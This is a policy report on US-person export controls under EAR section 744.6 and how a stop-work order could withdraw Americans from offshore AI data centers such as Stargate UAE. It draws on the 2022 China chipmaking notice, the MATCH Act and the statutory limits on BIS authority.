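# US-person export controls and Americans working at foreign AI data centers

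## What a US-person rule is, and what an order to stop work would be for

Export controls are laws that require a government license before certain goods, software or technical knowledge may go to certain countries or buyers. The main US rules for civilian goods, and for "dual-use" goods with both civilian and military uses, are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. Under most of these rules, whether a shipment needs a license depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what the recipient will do with it. A US-person rule instead bars Americans from helping with a named activity abroad, even when no American goods are involved.

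The ordinary rules reach quite far on their own. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), the 2018 statute that underlies the EAR, defines an export in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* as sending an item out of the country, or releasing technology or source code about it to a foreign person inside the country. BIS defines "technology" as the information necessary to develop, produce, operate, install, maintain or repair an item, and a conversation can convey it as well as a blueprint can. BIS also claims jurisdiction over many goods that foreign companies make with American technology. Everything within that jurisdiction is an "item subject to the EAR", and the ordinary rules do not apply to items outside it.

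### An American engineer and a Dutch machine

Suppose an American engineer repairs a Dutch company's chipmaking machine at a plant in China. Assume the machine is outside US jurisdiction, though many Dutch machines are not, because they contain American parts or technology. The engineer brings no American parts and works from the Dutch maker's manuals, so no item subject to the EAR changes hands and the item-based rules require no license. Section 744.6 of the EAR, the US-person rule, can still require one because she is American. Since October 2022 it has covered the servicing of certain non-American equipment at Chinese plants that make advanced chips. A Dutch colleague doing the same repair would not need a license under this rule.

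Whether the engineer needs a license also depends on her employer. The section's current text, in eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, exempts individual Americans from the chip provisions if they work for a company headquartered in the United States or in Country Group A:5 or A:6, which are lists of partner countries. The exemption doesn't apply if the company's majority owner is headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China. The Netherlands is in A:5, so if the Dutch maker sends the engineer to China, the chip provisions don't apply to her. If the Chinese chipmaker hires her directly, she needs a license that BIS will presumptively deny. Similarly, a freelancer may be free to work for one client but need a license to do the same work for another. The older weapons provisions in section 744.6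 have no such exemption.

### Who counts as a US person

BIS defines "US person" in section 772.1 of the EAR. The term covers US citizens, permanent residents, and people with protected status under immigration law, chiefly refugees and asylees. It also covers companies and other legal entities organized under US law, "including foreign branches", and "any person in the United States". This definition applies to section 744.6 and a few other sections. Other parts of the EAR define the term differently, so a drafter has to cite the right definition.

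An American who lives abroad is a US person for as long as she remains a citizen. Living in Abu Dhabi for twenty years and working for an Emirati employer does not change her status, although it may bring her within an exemption like the one for chips. The older Export Administration Act, as it stands in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2014), excluded Americans who lived abroad and worked for a foreign employer, but included foreign subsidiaries. The definition behind section 744.6 covers those Americans but not foreign subsidiaries.

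An Indian engineer on a work visa in California who maintains servers in Abu Dhabi remotely is a US person because he is in the United States. A parallel definition in a Justice Department rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *United States person or U.S. person*, includes nearly the same example, in which a foreign citizen who is in the country is a US person. The item-based rules, however, treat the engineer as a foreigner. Under the EAR, as Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains, an employer who releases controlled technology to him makes an export to the country of his most recent citizenship or permanent residency. He can therefore count as a foreign person when colleagues share technology with him and as a US person when he works for a customer overseas.

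When he moves to Dublin, he stops being a US person on the day he leaves, because he holds no green card and so meets no other part of the definition. He may then do the same work over the same connection without breaching the US-person rule himself. If his employer is an American company, though, it is still a US person, and it is still supplying the service he performs. An order would therefore cover the work he does for the company from Ireland only if it bound the company as well as individuals.

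How much work an order stops may depend on whether a foreign office is a branch or a subsidiary. A branch is part of the same legal entity. The Abu Dhabi branch of a Delaware corporation is therefore a US person, and its foreign engineers are doing a US person's work even if none of them is a US person. A subsidiary that the same corporation sets up under Emirati law is a separate foreign entity, so it falls outside the definition even if the American parent owns every share. The rule still covers the parent when it lends engineers or supplies support, and it covers any Americans on the subsidiary's staff. But a subsidiary whose staff all came from Britain, India and the Emirates could carry on by itself without breaching the rule.

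BIS uses a wider definition in its rules for encryption items. There, a "U.S. subsidiary" includes a foreign company if an American company holds at least 25 percent of the votes and nobody else holds as many, or if an American company can appoint the foreign company's chief operating officer. A drafter who wanted to cover a foreign-incorporated operator could borrow this wording, but might not have the legal authority to use it.

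### From weapons programs to military intelligence

The US-person rule comes from weapons policy. In the early 1990s, under the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative, the US government began to control help for foreign weapons programs as well as sales of listed goods. It reasoned that a specialist's skill could advance a missile program wherever the equipment came from.

The text still reflects that origin. The first four prohibitions in section 744.6 concern nuclear explosive devices, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and whole plants for making chemical-weapons precursors. The prohibition on chemical and biological weapons applies worldwide, while the others apply only to certain countries. All four prohibit "support", which the eCFR text defines very broadly. It covers shipping or transferring foreign-made items that the US person knows will serve the listed activity, and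 helping someone else to do so. It also covers performing "any contract, service, or employment" that the person knows may assist the activity, such as servicing, financing, storing or transporting. The rule depends heavily on what the person knows, so an electrician who has no idea that a building houses a weapons laboratory is in a different position from one who has read the plans.

The legal basis for the EAR changed in 2018, when Congress passed ECRA. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions of Terms* (2017) cites the older export statute, the emergency-powers statute and a 2001 executive order as the authority for the EAR's definitions. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions of Terms* (2019) puts ECRA first. ECRA gives the Commerce Department express power over certain activities of US persons, and its list of those activities will matter greatly to anyone writing an order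 about a data center.

In January 2021 BIS added the fifth prohibition, on support for military-intelligence end uses and end users. It now applies to Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and the countries under the broadest US restrictions, such as Iran and Cuba. A US person could now need a license because of who the customer was, even if no weapon was involved. The licensing standard is also stricter than the one for weapons. BIS denies a weapons-related application if the support would make a material contribution, but it presumes denial for military-intelligence applications.

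Under Section 744.6, BIS may also notify a company or individual, or the public through the Federal Register, that an activity now requires a license because it "could involve" support for one of the five listed purposes. Lawyers call this an is-informed notice. BIS used this power in 2022 to cover Chinese chipmaking. None of the five prohibitions mentions computing or AI.

### The Abu Dhabi campus

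In this report, an offshore cluster is a data center outside the United States with enough AI chips to train or run the most capable models. The clearest example is under construction outside Abu Dhabi, the capital of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). In May 2025 the US and UAE presidents unveiled a plan for a 5-gigawatt (GW) campus covering 10 square miles. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) described it as the largest such deployment outside the United States. The first phase is a 1 GW cluster named Stargate UAE. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* gave 2026 as the date for the first 200 megawatts (MW) and said the partners had worked out the agreement in close coordination with the US government.

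Khazna Data Centers, a subsidiary of the Emirati AI company G42, is developing the Stargate UAE site, according to Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025). G42 pays for the buildings, as IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* reported. G42 is controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser and the president's brother. The site's owner is therefore closely tied to the host state, the government of the country where the cluster stands.

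American companies supply and run Stargate UAE. Under the partners' joint announcement, SoftBank Group's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (2025), OpenAI and Oracle operate the cluster, Nvidia supplies its GB300 systems, and Cisco provides networking and security. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, is also a partner. The announcement does not name the owner of the chips or the legal entities through which OpenAI and Oracle will operate. An official would have to find out both, since an operating company incorporated in the UAE would not itself be a US person.

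Public accounts differ in emphasis on who will use the cluster. The U.S. Department of Commerce said that the campus's computing power was reserved for large American cloud companies and approved cloud providers. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said in the partners' announcement that every Emirati government agency and commercial institution would be able to connect its data to advanced models there. Both can be true if Emirati customers buy access through American providers. An order to stop work could then cut off ministries and hospitals along with AI developers.

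Work on Stargate UAE continued during the war with Iran. The head of Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state investment fund, said in December 2025 that more than 5,000 workers were on site and that the first 200 MW would be ready in the third quarter of 2026, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). After the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian strikes in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centers in the Emirates, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops. The Saudi business daily Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) reported that state-backed companies kept building after taking steps to protect their workers. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*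 (September 2026) reported that people familiar with the project expected the first phase to go ahead with added protection and the rest of the 5 GW to move to several sites around the country.

It is less certain whether the first 200 MW is running in December 2026. Reuters still reported it as due during the year, and on October 28, after the third-quarter date had passed, the business newsletter EnterpriseAM described Stargate UAE as under construction. An official should probably plan for a first block at or near switch-on, with most of the 1 GW still to come, and confirm this with the operators before drafting anything. US policy toward the Emirates has meanwhile become friendlier. A July 2026 rule moved the country into Country Group A:5 and lets G42 and its computing arm Core42 buy advanced American chips without a license until April 6, 2027. Eight American companies, including OpenAI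 and Oracle, received license-free status for what they build there.

### Three purposes of a stop-work order

In this report, a stop-work order is a US-person rule or an is-informed notice that requires Americans to stop work at an offshore cluster. An official might want one for three different reasons, and wording that serves one purpose could fail to serve another.

**Halting an American company's own run.** Suppose OpenAI is training a model in Abu Dhabi and the US government decides that the training must stop. An order addressed to the company may well be enough, because its engineers can end the run, often from another continent. The company is a US person under any reading of the definition, its executives are within reach of US courts, and it depends on BIS for future chip shipments. Its foreign engineers take instructions from it just as the Americans do, so the order need not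 distinguish between them. If a foreign subsidiary operates the site, the parent can still tell it to stop.

A general withdrawal of Americans would be a worse way to stop the run. It would remove people who keep the building safe and serve unrelated customers, and foreign colleagues could keep the run going. The order to the company works only if the company controls the run. If G42 or another tenant has a copy of the model and access to enough of the machines, it can continue the run after the company has obeyed.

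**Withdrawing American operators from a host-owned site.** Here the computation belongs to someone other than the American operator. The Emirati owner might have admitted a customer outside the approved group, or begun its own training run that Washington considers dangerous. An order to OpenAI would end only OpenAI's part in the site. To withdraw American help in general, the order would also have to bind Oracle, the suppliers' field engineers, and individual Americans employed by Khazna or G42, who do not work for an American company. The Emirates has been in Country Group A:5 since July 2026, so if the new order copied the exemption in the chip provisions, those individuals could stay. The order's success would depend on how much of the work the owner can do without the Americans, whereas in the first case the run stops when the company complies.

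**Denying help to a host that has taken over a site.** If the host state seizes the cluster, an instruction to the American operators to stop operating it comes too late, because they have already lost the site. The order would instead bar them, and everyone else it covers, from helping afterward through remote repairs, consulting contracts or finding replacement parts in a third country. The item-based rules would cover shipments of American spares and software, and the US-person rule would cover Americans' skills and their help with foreign-made parts. Individuals matter most here, because the host can offer them money to stay or make it hard for them to leave. Time also matters, because the machines may run for a while without help, and the order can only make them harder to keep running.

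## The use of the rule against Chinese chipmaking since 2022

On October 7, 2022, BIS announced controls on advanced chips and chipmaking in China. Most were item-based rules that restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China and of American tools and parts to Chinese plants that make advanced chips. The package also included a public is-informed notice under section 744.6, which required Americans to get a license for certain work connected with those plants and gave them five days to comply. The notice is the closest precedent for a stop-work order because it took specialists away from plants whose machines need constant attention.

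BIS based the notice on the weapons provisions of section 744.6. It argued that advanced chips help a country develop weapons of mass destruction, so an American who helps China make such chips could be supporting a listed activity. When it revised the controls a year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) recorded a commenter's objection that no American ally had told its citizens that helping an advanced Chinese chip plant might amount to helping a weapons program. BIS responded with the exemption for Americans whose employers are based in the United States or a partner country.

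### The work that needed a license

The notice covered plants in China that make chips meeting any of three thresholds, listed in Tom's Hardware's *Two execs of China-based chipmaking tools producer resign to meet U.S. requirements*. For logic chips, such as processors, the threshold was the 14- or 16-nanometer (nm) class or finer, with modern three-dimensional transistors. For DRAM, a computer's working memory, it was 18 nm or less, and for NAND, which stores files, it was 128 layers or more. The best-known Chinese companies are SMIC in logic, CXMT in DRAM and Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) in NAND.

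BIS explained on October 28 that Americans now needed a license to authorize or carry out the delivery of equipment to a covered plant, or to service it there, including maintenance, repair and overhaul. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues First FAQs for Chinese Supercomputing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Export Controls* reproduces the agency's answers. These restrictions applied only to items *not* subject to the EAR, since the item-based rules in the same package covered American tools.

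If a foreign item matched the US control list's descriptions of chipmaking equipment, materials, software or technology, Americans needed a license even if they didn't know whether the plant was advanced. In other cases, BIS expected them to check public information, market data and the customer's statements about end use.

BIS treated each building as a separate plant. An American could repair a machine in a building that made older chips even if the rule covered the building next door, but if one building had production lines for both older and advanced chips, the rule covered the whole building. The drafter of an order for a data center campus would also have to decide what unit the order applied to, and one building might hold machines for several customers.

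BIS's answers also excluded clerical staff who arranged shipments or prepared financial documents, unless they knew of a violation. They excluded people whose development or production work was not directly tied to supplying or servicing specific items for an advanced plant. An American who designed memory cells for YMTC, but did not approve deliveries or repair machines, therefore probably needed no license. By the time BIS published the answers, YMTC had asked some of its American employees to leave.

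### The first three weeks

American toolmakers were the first to act. In the week after the rule's announcement, Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China’s Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban* reported, citing anonymous sources, that Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research were pulling employees from YMTC or preparing to. Toolmakers often post staff at customers' plants to fine-tune the manufacturing process, so the withdrawals affected daily production as well as new installations. KLA and Lam withdrew dozens of support staff and paused upgrades of specialized tools, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in SupplyChainBrain's *U.S. Suppliers Halt Operations at Top Chinese Memory Chip Maker*.

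S&P Global reported that KLA had stopped servicing production lines for advanced chips throughout China, not just at YMTC. It also cited a South China Morning Post report that Lam had removed American engineers from its Chinese operations.

ASML, a Dutch company that makes lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon wafers with light, has many employees in the United States. An internal letter told them to stop servicing, shipping to or supporting any customer in China until the company had worked out which plants the rule covered. An ASML spokesman confirmed the letter to Whalen for *Western suppliers cut ties with Chinese chipmakers as U.S. curbs bite*, and Monique Mols, the company's head of communications, confirmed it to Bloomberg's Koc (2022). The freeze covered nearly the same people as BIS's definition of a US person. Lawyers told Whalen that companies commonly suspend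 business broadly after new restrictions and resume part of it once they have read the rules.

On October 19 ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, called the direct impact of the new US curbs "fairly limited" in a video quoted in Bloomberg's *ASML Sees ‘Fairly Limited’ Impact From Latest US Curbs on China* (2022). He said ASML was a European company with limited American technology in its machines and could keep shipping its less advanced tools from Europe to Chinese customers. Its chief executive expected the indirect effect to be about 5 percent of the order backlog. By then Bloomberg was reporting the withdrawal of Applied, KLA and Lam staff from YMTC without citing anonymous sources.

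At about the same time, the Chinese chipmaker YMTC asked Americans in core technical positions to leave, according to Reuters' *China's YMTC asks core U.S. employees to leave* (2022). The number affected was unclear. Thubron's *Chinese chipmaker YMTC is asking American employees to leave the company* adds that some of those who left had been key to YMTC's advances in NAND, and TrendForce's *If U.S. Intensifies Sanctions, Yangtze Memory's Efforts at Tech Catch Up* (2022) describes the departures as resignations that the company allowed. All three accounts rely on the same Financial Times story, which cited four people close to the company, so they don't corroborate one another.

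Naura, China's largest maker of chipmaking tools, told its American engineers to stop research and development immediately, the South China Morning Post reported, citing one source briefed on the decision. The newspaper also reported that Naura's rival AMEC said business was normal. But two AMEC executives later resigned to meet the US requirements, according to Tom's Hardware.

The Wall Street Journal counted 43 Americans in senior posts at 16 publicly traded Chinese chip companies, using filings and company websites. *What about US export controls* (Jeong) cites the count and notes that most of them were chief executives, vice presidents and the like. Almost all had moved to China after years at chip or tool companies in Silicon Valley, according to Mezha.Media. The figure is a minimum because it leaves out private companies, such as YMTC, and ordinary engineers, whose departure would affect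 a plant soonest. *Biden’s chip controls may force Chinese-Americans working in China’s semiconductor firms* (Gordon, 2022) described hundreds of Chinese-American executives who might have to choose between their citizenship and their job.

On October 28, BIS published its answers. Bloomberg's *U.S. Ban on Americans at China Chip Companies Narrower Than Expected* (2022) concluded that the rule seemed to be aimed mostly at Americans in certain functions at equipment makers. So for three weeks companies had obeyed a broader rule than the one BIS said it had written. That helped if the aim was a quick withdrawal, but some people lost their jobs for no purpose that BIS had intended. Vague wording could produce an equally quick withdrawal from a data center, but it would also drive out people the site needs for safety.

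### Which rule did what

The US-person rule may not have caused everything described in the previous few paragraphs. Bloomberg said in its first report that it was unclear whether the toolmakers were leaving YMTC because of the new rules or because BIS had also put YMTC on the Unverified List, which restricts sales to companies whose use of American goods BIS has been unable to check.

The item-based rules probably explain most of the American toolmakers' withdrawal. Applied, KLA and Lam mainly service their own machines, using their own parts, software and repair manuals, nearly all of which are subject to the EAR. Even if BIS had never issued the US-person notice, these companies would still have needed licenses for the parts and know-how that their engineers take to advanced Chinese plants. According to S&P Global's summary, Applied estimated that the controls would cut its sales by about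 $400 million in one quarter. That figure mainly measures lost sales of machines and parts, so it is weak evidence of the effect of forbidding Americans to work at such plants.

ASML is closer to a clean comparison, because it had both American and non-American staff while its machines and customers stayed the same. The Americans stopped, the others continued, and ASML expected the effect to be "fairly limited". ASML had reason to reassure investors, and the phrase describes its own business, not its customers' production. Still, the result is what we would expect if ASML could hand its US staff's Chinese work to colleagues elsewhere. Where the US-person rule applied alone, then, a foreign supplier seems to have worked around it in less than two weeks.

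The remaining effect is the loss of American employees at Chinese chipmakers. Only the US-person rule could have caused this, since an item-based rule would not have made YMTC dismiss an American engineer who used only knowledge he already had. This effect is also the hardest to measure. The reports describe some of the people as important but give no numbers, and YMTC is a private company that need not publish its operating results, as Yole Group notes. Even a clear fall in YMTC's output would be weak evidence of this effect, because global sales of memory chips fell by 10 percent in 2022 and YMTC was losing access to American tools at the same time. Isolating the effect of the departures would require yield records from production lines that lost American engineers and from similar lines that didn't.

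The withdrawals also took away a source of information the US government had about what the plants were doing. In its 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security responded to a commenter who feared that Chinese plants would resell American machines to military producers. The bureau mentioned, among other safeguards, that equipment exporters typically have staff on site.

### The plants in 2026

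Forecasts in October 2022 were bleak for the Chinese companies. Martijn Rasser, of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Whalen that the US-person rule would freeze China's abilities and also lead to "a degradation over time". An analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence halved his estimate of SMIC's 2023 growth. However, one of Bloomberg's sources expected YMTC to keep some lines running on stockpiled components.

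Four years later the plants are running, and some have moved well past the thresholds. SMIC has production lines for 7 nm chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, while the threshold for logic chips was 14 to 16 nm. Those lines depend on lithography machines from ASML and Japan's Nikon. China has no domestic equivalent for volume production. The Chinese company SMEE has built a comparable machine, but nobody has confirmed that any plant uses it in production.

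IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that more than 300 ASML machines operate in China and that 33 percent of the company's €32.7 billion revenue in 2025, or about €10.8 billion, came from China. It also reports that CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough ASML machines to expand for three years. Companies would have little reason to buy so far ahead if their plants were deteriorating for lack of skilled help.

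Progress at the most advanced end has been slower. SMIC makes its 7 nm chips with deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the older generation. Finer circuits need either extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which ASML has never sold to a Chinese customer, or repeated passes with DUV machines. Each extra pass adds cost and a chance of defects, which an analyst told Fortune (2024) makes volume production at nodes like 5 nm less economically viable. At the time, one person said, engineers on at least one trial line had to remove Chinese equipment and reinstall foreign equipment to get reasonable output.

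The best explanation for the plants' survival is that foreign service never stopped. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that the Netherlands and Japan still let ASML and Tokyo Electron, a Japanese toolmaker, service machines in Chinese plants, including machines they can no longer sell there. Both companies have offices across China. Rasser's forecast therefore hasn't had a fair test. Chinese plants lost American staff and a supply of American parts, but they kept the people who maintain the lithography machines, the one type of tool that China cannot replace. If they had lost those people too, the forecast might have been much more accurate.

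### Former ASML engineers and the Shenzhen prototype

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a team in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen finished a prototype EUV machine in early 2025. The machine generates EUV light but had produced no working chips by December 2025. The government wants working chips by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. Reuters relied on two unnamed people for most of this, and on a third and sometimes others for particular points.

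Former ASML engineers built China's prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine. They include recently retired engineers and scientists who were born in China, and Reuters' sources said that copying ASML's machines would have been nearly impossible without their expertise. One recruit received an identity card in a false name along with his signing bonus, then recognized former colleagues at the site who were also using aliases. Signing bonuses started at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000), and recruits also got help buying a home. Lin Nan, who once led ASML's work on light sources, now works at a Shanghai institute, where his team filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months.

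The Shenzhen prototype came from a six-year program that began before the October 2022 rule, so it should not be counted as a consequence of the rule. China began its drive to recruit chip specialists abroad in 2019. Two ASML employees of Chinese nationality in the Netherlands said that Huawei, the Chinese electronics company that coordinates much of the project, had been approaching them since at least 2020. The prototype does show how a government can get expertise from people whom a US-person rule doesn't normally cover, such as Chinese citizens who have retired from a Dutch company. ASML told Reuters that it cannot control where former employees work. European privacy law limits its ability to track them, and non-disclosure agreements are hard to enforce across borders. In 2019, ASML won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer accused of stealing trade secrets, but he filed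 for bankruptcy and still operates in Beijing with government support, according to court documents.

The project used money and secrecy to recruit skilled staff within a few years, but in 2025 missing parts were holding it up. The prototype lags behind ASML's machines largely because the researchers cannot get precision optics like those from Carl Zeiss, ASML's German supplier. They take parts from older ASML machines and buy others on the secondhand market, sometimes through intermediaries that hide the buyer. Auctions in China were still selling older ASML equipment in October 2025. About 100 recent graduates take components apart and put them back together while a camera films each desk.

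### Lost time or faster replacement

One reading of this record is that the controls set Chinese companies back by years. YMTC lost engineers who were important to its main product, and American toolmakers stopped upgrading its machines. Reuters' sources on the EUV project, who had no obvious reason to make US policy look effective, said that export restrictions had slowed China's progress toward self-sufficiency for years and limited Huawei's production of advanced chips.

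On the second reading, the controls pushed Chinese companies to learn to do without Americans. Commenters warned BIS early on that foreign companies would design American products out of their supply chains. Yole Group reported that a week after the rule, YMTC was still recruiting graduates and offering them homes in Wuhan at 40 percent below market value. In late 2025, a Chinese speaker named Wang told NPR (2025) that companies could no longer follow their old development mindset and had to find their own paths. He saw no major technical barriers to chipmaking, only a need for time and resources. ChinaTalk judges that Chinese etching and deposition tools, which remove and add thin layers of material on a wafer, are already at or near the level that advanced production requires.

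The first reading is better supported for the controls as a whole than for the US-person rule. Huawei's limited output and the trouble on the trial line both have more to do with equipment than with American staff. Under the rule itself, companies lost a few dozen or perhaps a few hundred people, some of them important, but could hire others. The dates weaken the second reading, since China's self-sufficiency program and its recruiting abroad were under way before October 2022. The controls may well have sped them up, because Chinese chipmakers that could no longer buy American tools had more reason to try Naura's and AMEC's, but China would have trained its own engineers and built its own tools in any case.

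The readings also concern different periods. Americans were leaving YMTC within days of the rule, while replacing foreign tools has taken years and is still incomplete in lithography. The early losses should matter more to an official who wants to interrupt a project for some months, and the replacement of foreign tools to one who hopes to keep a host state from running advanced machines for a decade.

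### Proposals to stop allied companies' engineers

Washington has tried to close the servicing gap for several years. Fortune (2024) reported that in April 2024 the Biden administration was urging the Netherlands to order its companies to stop servicing sensitive machines that Chinese plants had bought before Dutch export controls took effect that January. Bloomberg (2023) had already pointed out that China has few domestic ways to repair or replace broken foreign equipment, so limits on servicing could shrink its existing capacity over time. The Netherlands did not impose a general ban.

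Congress took up the idea in April 2026 with the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act. The House bill, as printed, called on allies to require licenses for exports to covered Chinese plants and for servicing there, with a policy of denying the licenses. The covered companies were SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong and Huawei. The bill gave allies 150 days to act before the United States would impose the controls itself. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has since passed a version.

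Representative Michael Baumgartner, who introduced the bill, offered a substitute text in committee. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) gives allied supplier countries 240 days to adopt matching controls, which the Commerce Secretary may extend once by up to 60 days. Press reports in November still gave 150 days, so an official would need to check which text is current. If any of these countries misses the deadline, the Secretary must require a license for "all servicing of any applicable item" at a key Chinese plant. BIS must also send is-informed letters to the chief executives of foreign toolmakers explaining the new duties and penalties.

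The bill would cover foreign engineers based on the machines they service. It defines an "applicable item" as anything that is subject to the EAR or that the United States could make subject to it. This includes a foreign machine that has any controlled American content or contains a chip presumed to come from American technology. Almost every modern chipmaking tool contains chips, so a Dutch or Chinese engineer who services an ASML machine in Wuhan would need a license for the same reason as an American. The approach is an obvious model for offshore clusters, where the United States would have to extend its jurisdiction less because it already claims jurisdiction over the Nvidia systems.

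Supporters of the bill argue that China is most vulnerable in its reliance on foreign servicing. According to ChinaTalk, ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at Chinese plants to calibrate machines, swap parts and do preventive maintenance, and some experts think all the machines would be inoperable within a year without them. IO+ describes a slower decline, with yields degrading within 12 to 18 months. Analysts at the investment research firm Bernstein, cited in Liberal.gr's *Η Νομοθεσία MATCH μπλοκάρει τις φιλοδοξίες της Κίνας στους ημιαγωγούς*, expect the bill to freeze China's advanced capacity at about its current level and make maintenance nearly impossible. Supporters also make a fairness argument, since American toolmakers gave up this work in 2022 and foreign rivals have since earned as much as a quarter of their income from it.

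The best objection, also in ChinaTalk, is that most of the engineers are already Chinese. ASML and Tokyo Electron hire local people for their field service in China, and toolmakers often use subcontractors, which in China would be Chinese companies. Some specialists fly in from the Netherlands or elsewhere for particular jobs. If ASML left, most of the people who repair its machines would still live nearby, and YMTC or SMIC could hire them for higher pay. A license requirement would legally apply to them, but the threat of a US fine or criminal charge would deter an engineer in Wuhan much less than it would a Dutch company that depends on American components.

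Parts would be harder to replace. The laser in a DUV machine wears out, and the usual suppliers are Cymer, which ASML owns, and Gigaphoton of Japan. ChinaTalk finds the bill too vague to show whether these companies could still deliver lasers, and doubts that the administration would enforce more than the minimum. It also names Beijing RSLaser as a possible Chinese supplier and describes a large trade in unauthorized spare parts. The forecasts of collapse within a year or so seem to assume that the plants lose engineers and parts at the same time. If only the companies' own staff left, the plants would probably last longer, but nobody can say with confidence how much longer, since no country has yet cut off service to these machines.

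ASML's Dassen said that a complete servicing ban could cut the company's revenue by 14 to 15 percent and its operating income by 16 to 17 percent, according to IO+. An earlier IO+ article, *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), put the sales at risk from the whole bill at up to $9 billion. These potential losses help to explain the Dutch government's objection to the bill. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on November 18 that the government had told Politico the bill's reach over ASML's China sales was unacceptable between partners. The government prefers to decide on licenses case by case.

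By December 3 the Dutch parliament had written to Congress. Its members argued that the MATCH Act would undermine the technological lead it was meant to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). With a crucial vote in Congress approaching, Prime Minister Rob Jetten was seeking European support against the bill, and he called it "extremely unwise" at an appearance in Paris with President Emmanuel Macron.

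## Finding the legal authority

As of December 2026, no known rule bars Americans from working at a foreign data center simply because it trains powerful AI models. BIS can already forbid some of that work, mainly where it may help weapons programs or Chinese military intelligence, and its chip rules limit what anyone may do with American hardware there. To go further, the government would probably have to interpret the weapons provisions more broadly, as BIS did for chipmaking in 2022, or use sanctions powers that require a declared national emergency.

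### The statute's short list

ECRA treats items and people differently. If an item falls under US jurisdiction, the President may control what anyone does with it. That includes foreigners who ship it between two foreign countries (a "reexport") or pass it to a new user or use inside one country (an "in-country transfer"). His power over Americans' activities does not depend on the item, but it covers only a few subjects. Under the U.S. Code's *Authority of the President*, he controls the activities of US persons, "wherever located", that relate to specific:

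- nuclear explosive devices;
- missiles, which in the EAR include long-range drones;
- chemical or biological weapons;
- whole plants for chemical weapons precursors, the ingredients of such weapons;
- foreign maritime nuclear projects, such as a reactor for a foreign navy's ships;
- foreign military, security or intelligence services.

AI, computing and chips are not on the list. Congress last changed it on December 23, 2022, when it added the word "security" to the last entry. That was eleven weeks after BIS issued its chipmaking notice, so a company fighting a stop-work order could argue that Congress had a chance to add chips or computing and chose not to. BIS could answer that Congress left the notice in place. Neither argument proves much, because the change was a small part of a very long defense act.

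The statute's declaration of policy is broader than its list of subjects. It includes terrorism and threatening military programs among the reasons to control "specific activities of United States persons". A court would probably use the declaration to interpret the list, but would be unlikely to let BIS add subjects based on the declaration.

The next section of the statute, 4813, sets out how Commerce applies the list. It requires Americans to get a license for activities that may support the design, production, operation or repair of anything in the first five entries. Those entries do not include foreign military, security and intelligence services. The section also lets Commerce notify Americans that they need a license, but only "if the activity involves" those kinds of support. The BIS regulation allows a notice when an activity "could involve" support. That is a much easier test to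 meet, and a court might question whether BIS had the authority to adopt it.

BIS can reply that section 4813 introduces its own list with "include", which might leave room for other items, and that the section also lets Commerce take any other necessary action the law does not prohibit. But the main list in section 4812 has no such opening word, and judges usually read a general power as a means of carrying out the specific ones. An order that fits one of the six entries is therefore safer.

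### The five prohibitions at a Gulf site

BIS turned most of this list into the five prohibitions of section 744.6(b) (eCFR, as of August 13, 2026). These prohibitions differ considerably in where they apply.

| Support for | Where the prohibition applies | Bearing on a Gulf cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosive devices | All countries except those on a list of exempt countries | Covers computing for a nuclear weapons program |
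| Missiles | Country Groups D:4 and E:2 | Covers computing for missile or long-range drone design, if the program's country is in either group |
| Chemical or biological weapons | Worldwide | Covers computing for such weapons, whoever the customer is |
| Whole plants for chemical weapons precursors | All countries outside the Australia Group, a club of states that coordinate chemical and biological export controls | Very little, unless the cluster helps to design such a plant |
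| Military-intelligence end uses and end users | China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela, and the countries in Groups E:1 and E:2 | Covers a customer from one of these countries, but no Gulf state's own services |

Country Group D:4 is the EAR's list of countries that raise missile concerns, and it has long included the Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. The July 2026 rule put the Emirates in the less restricted Group A:5. Before relying on the missile entry, an official should check whether the rule also removed the Emirates from D:4.

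All four weapons prohibitions cover programs "in or by" the countries concerned, so a program can be covered even if its computers are in another country. If a Chinese institute rented servers in Abu Dhabi to design missiles, the program would still be China's. An American technician who knew what the servers were being used for, or whom BIS had notified, would need a license to keep them running, and so would her American employer.

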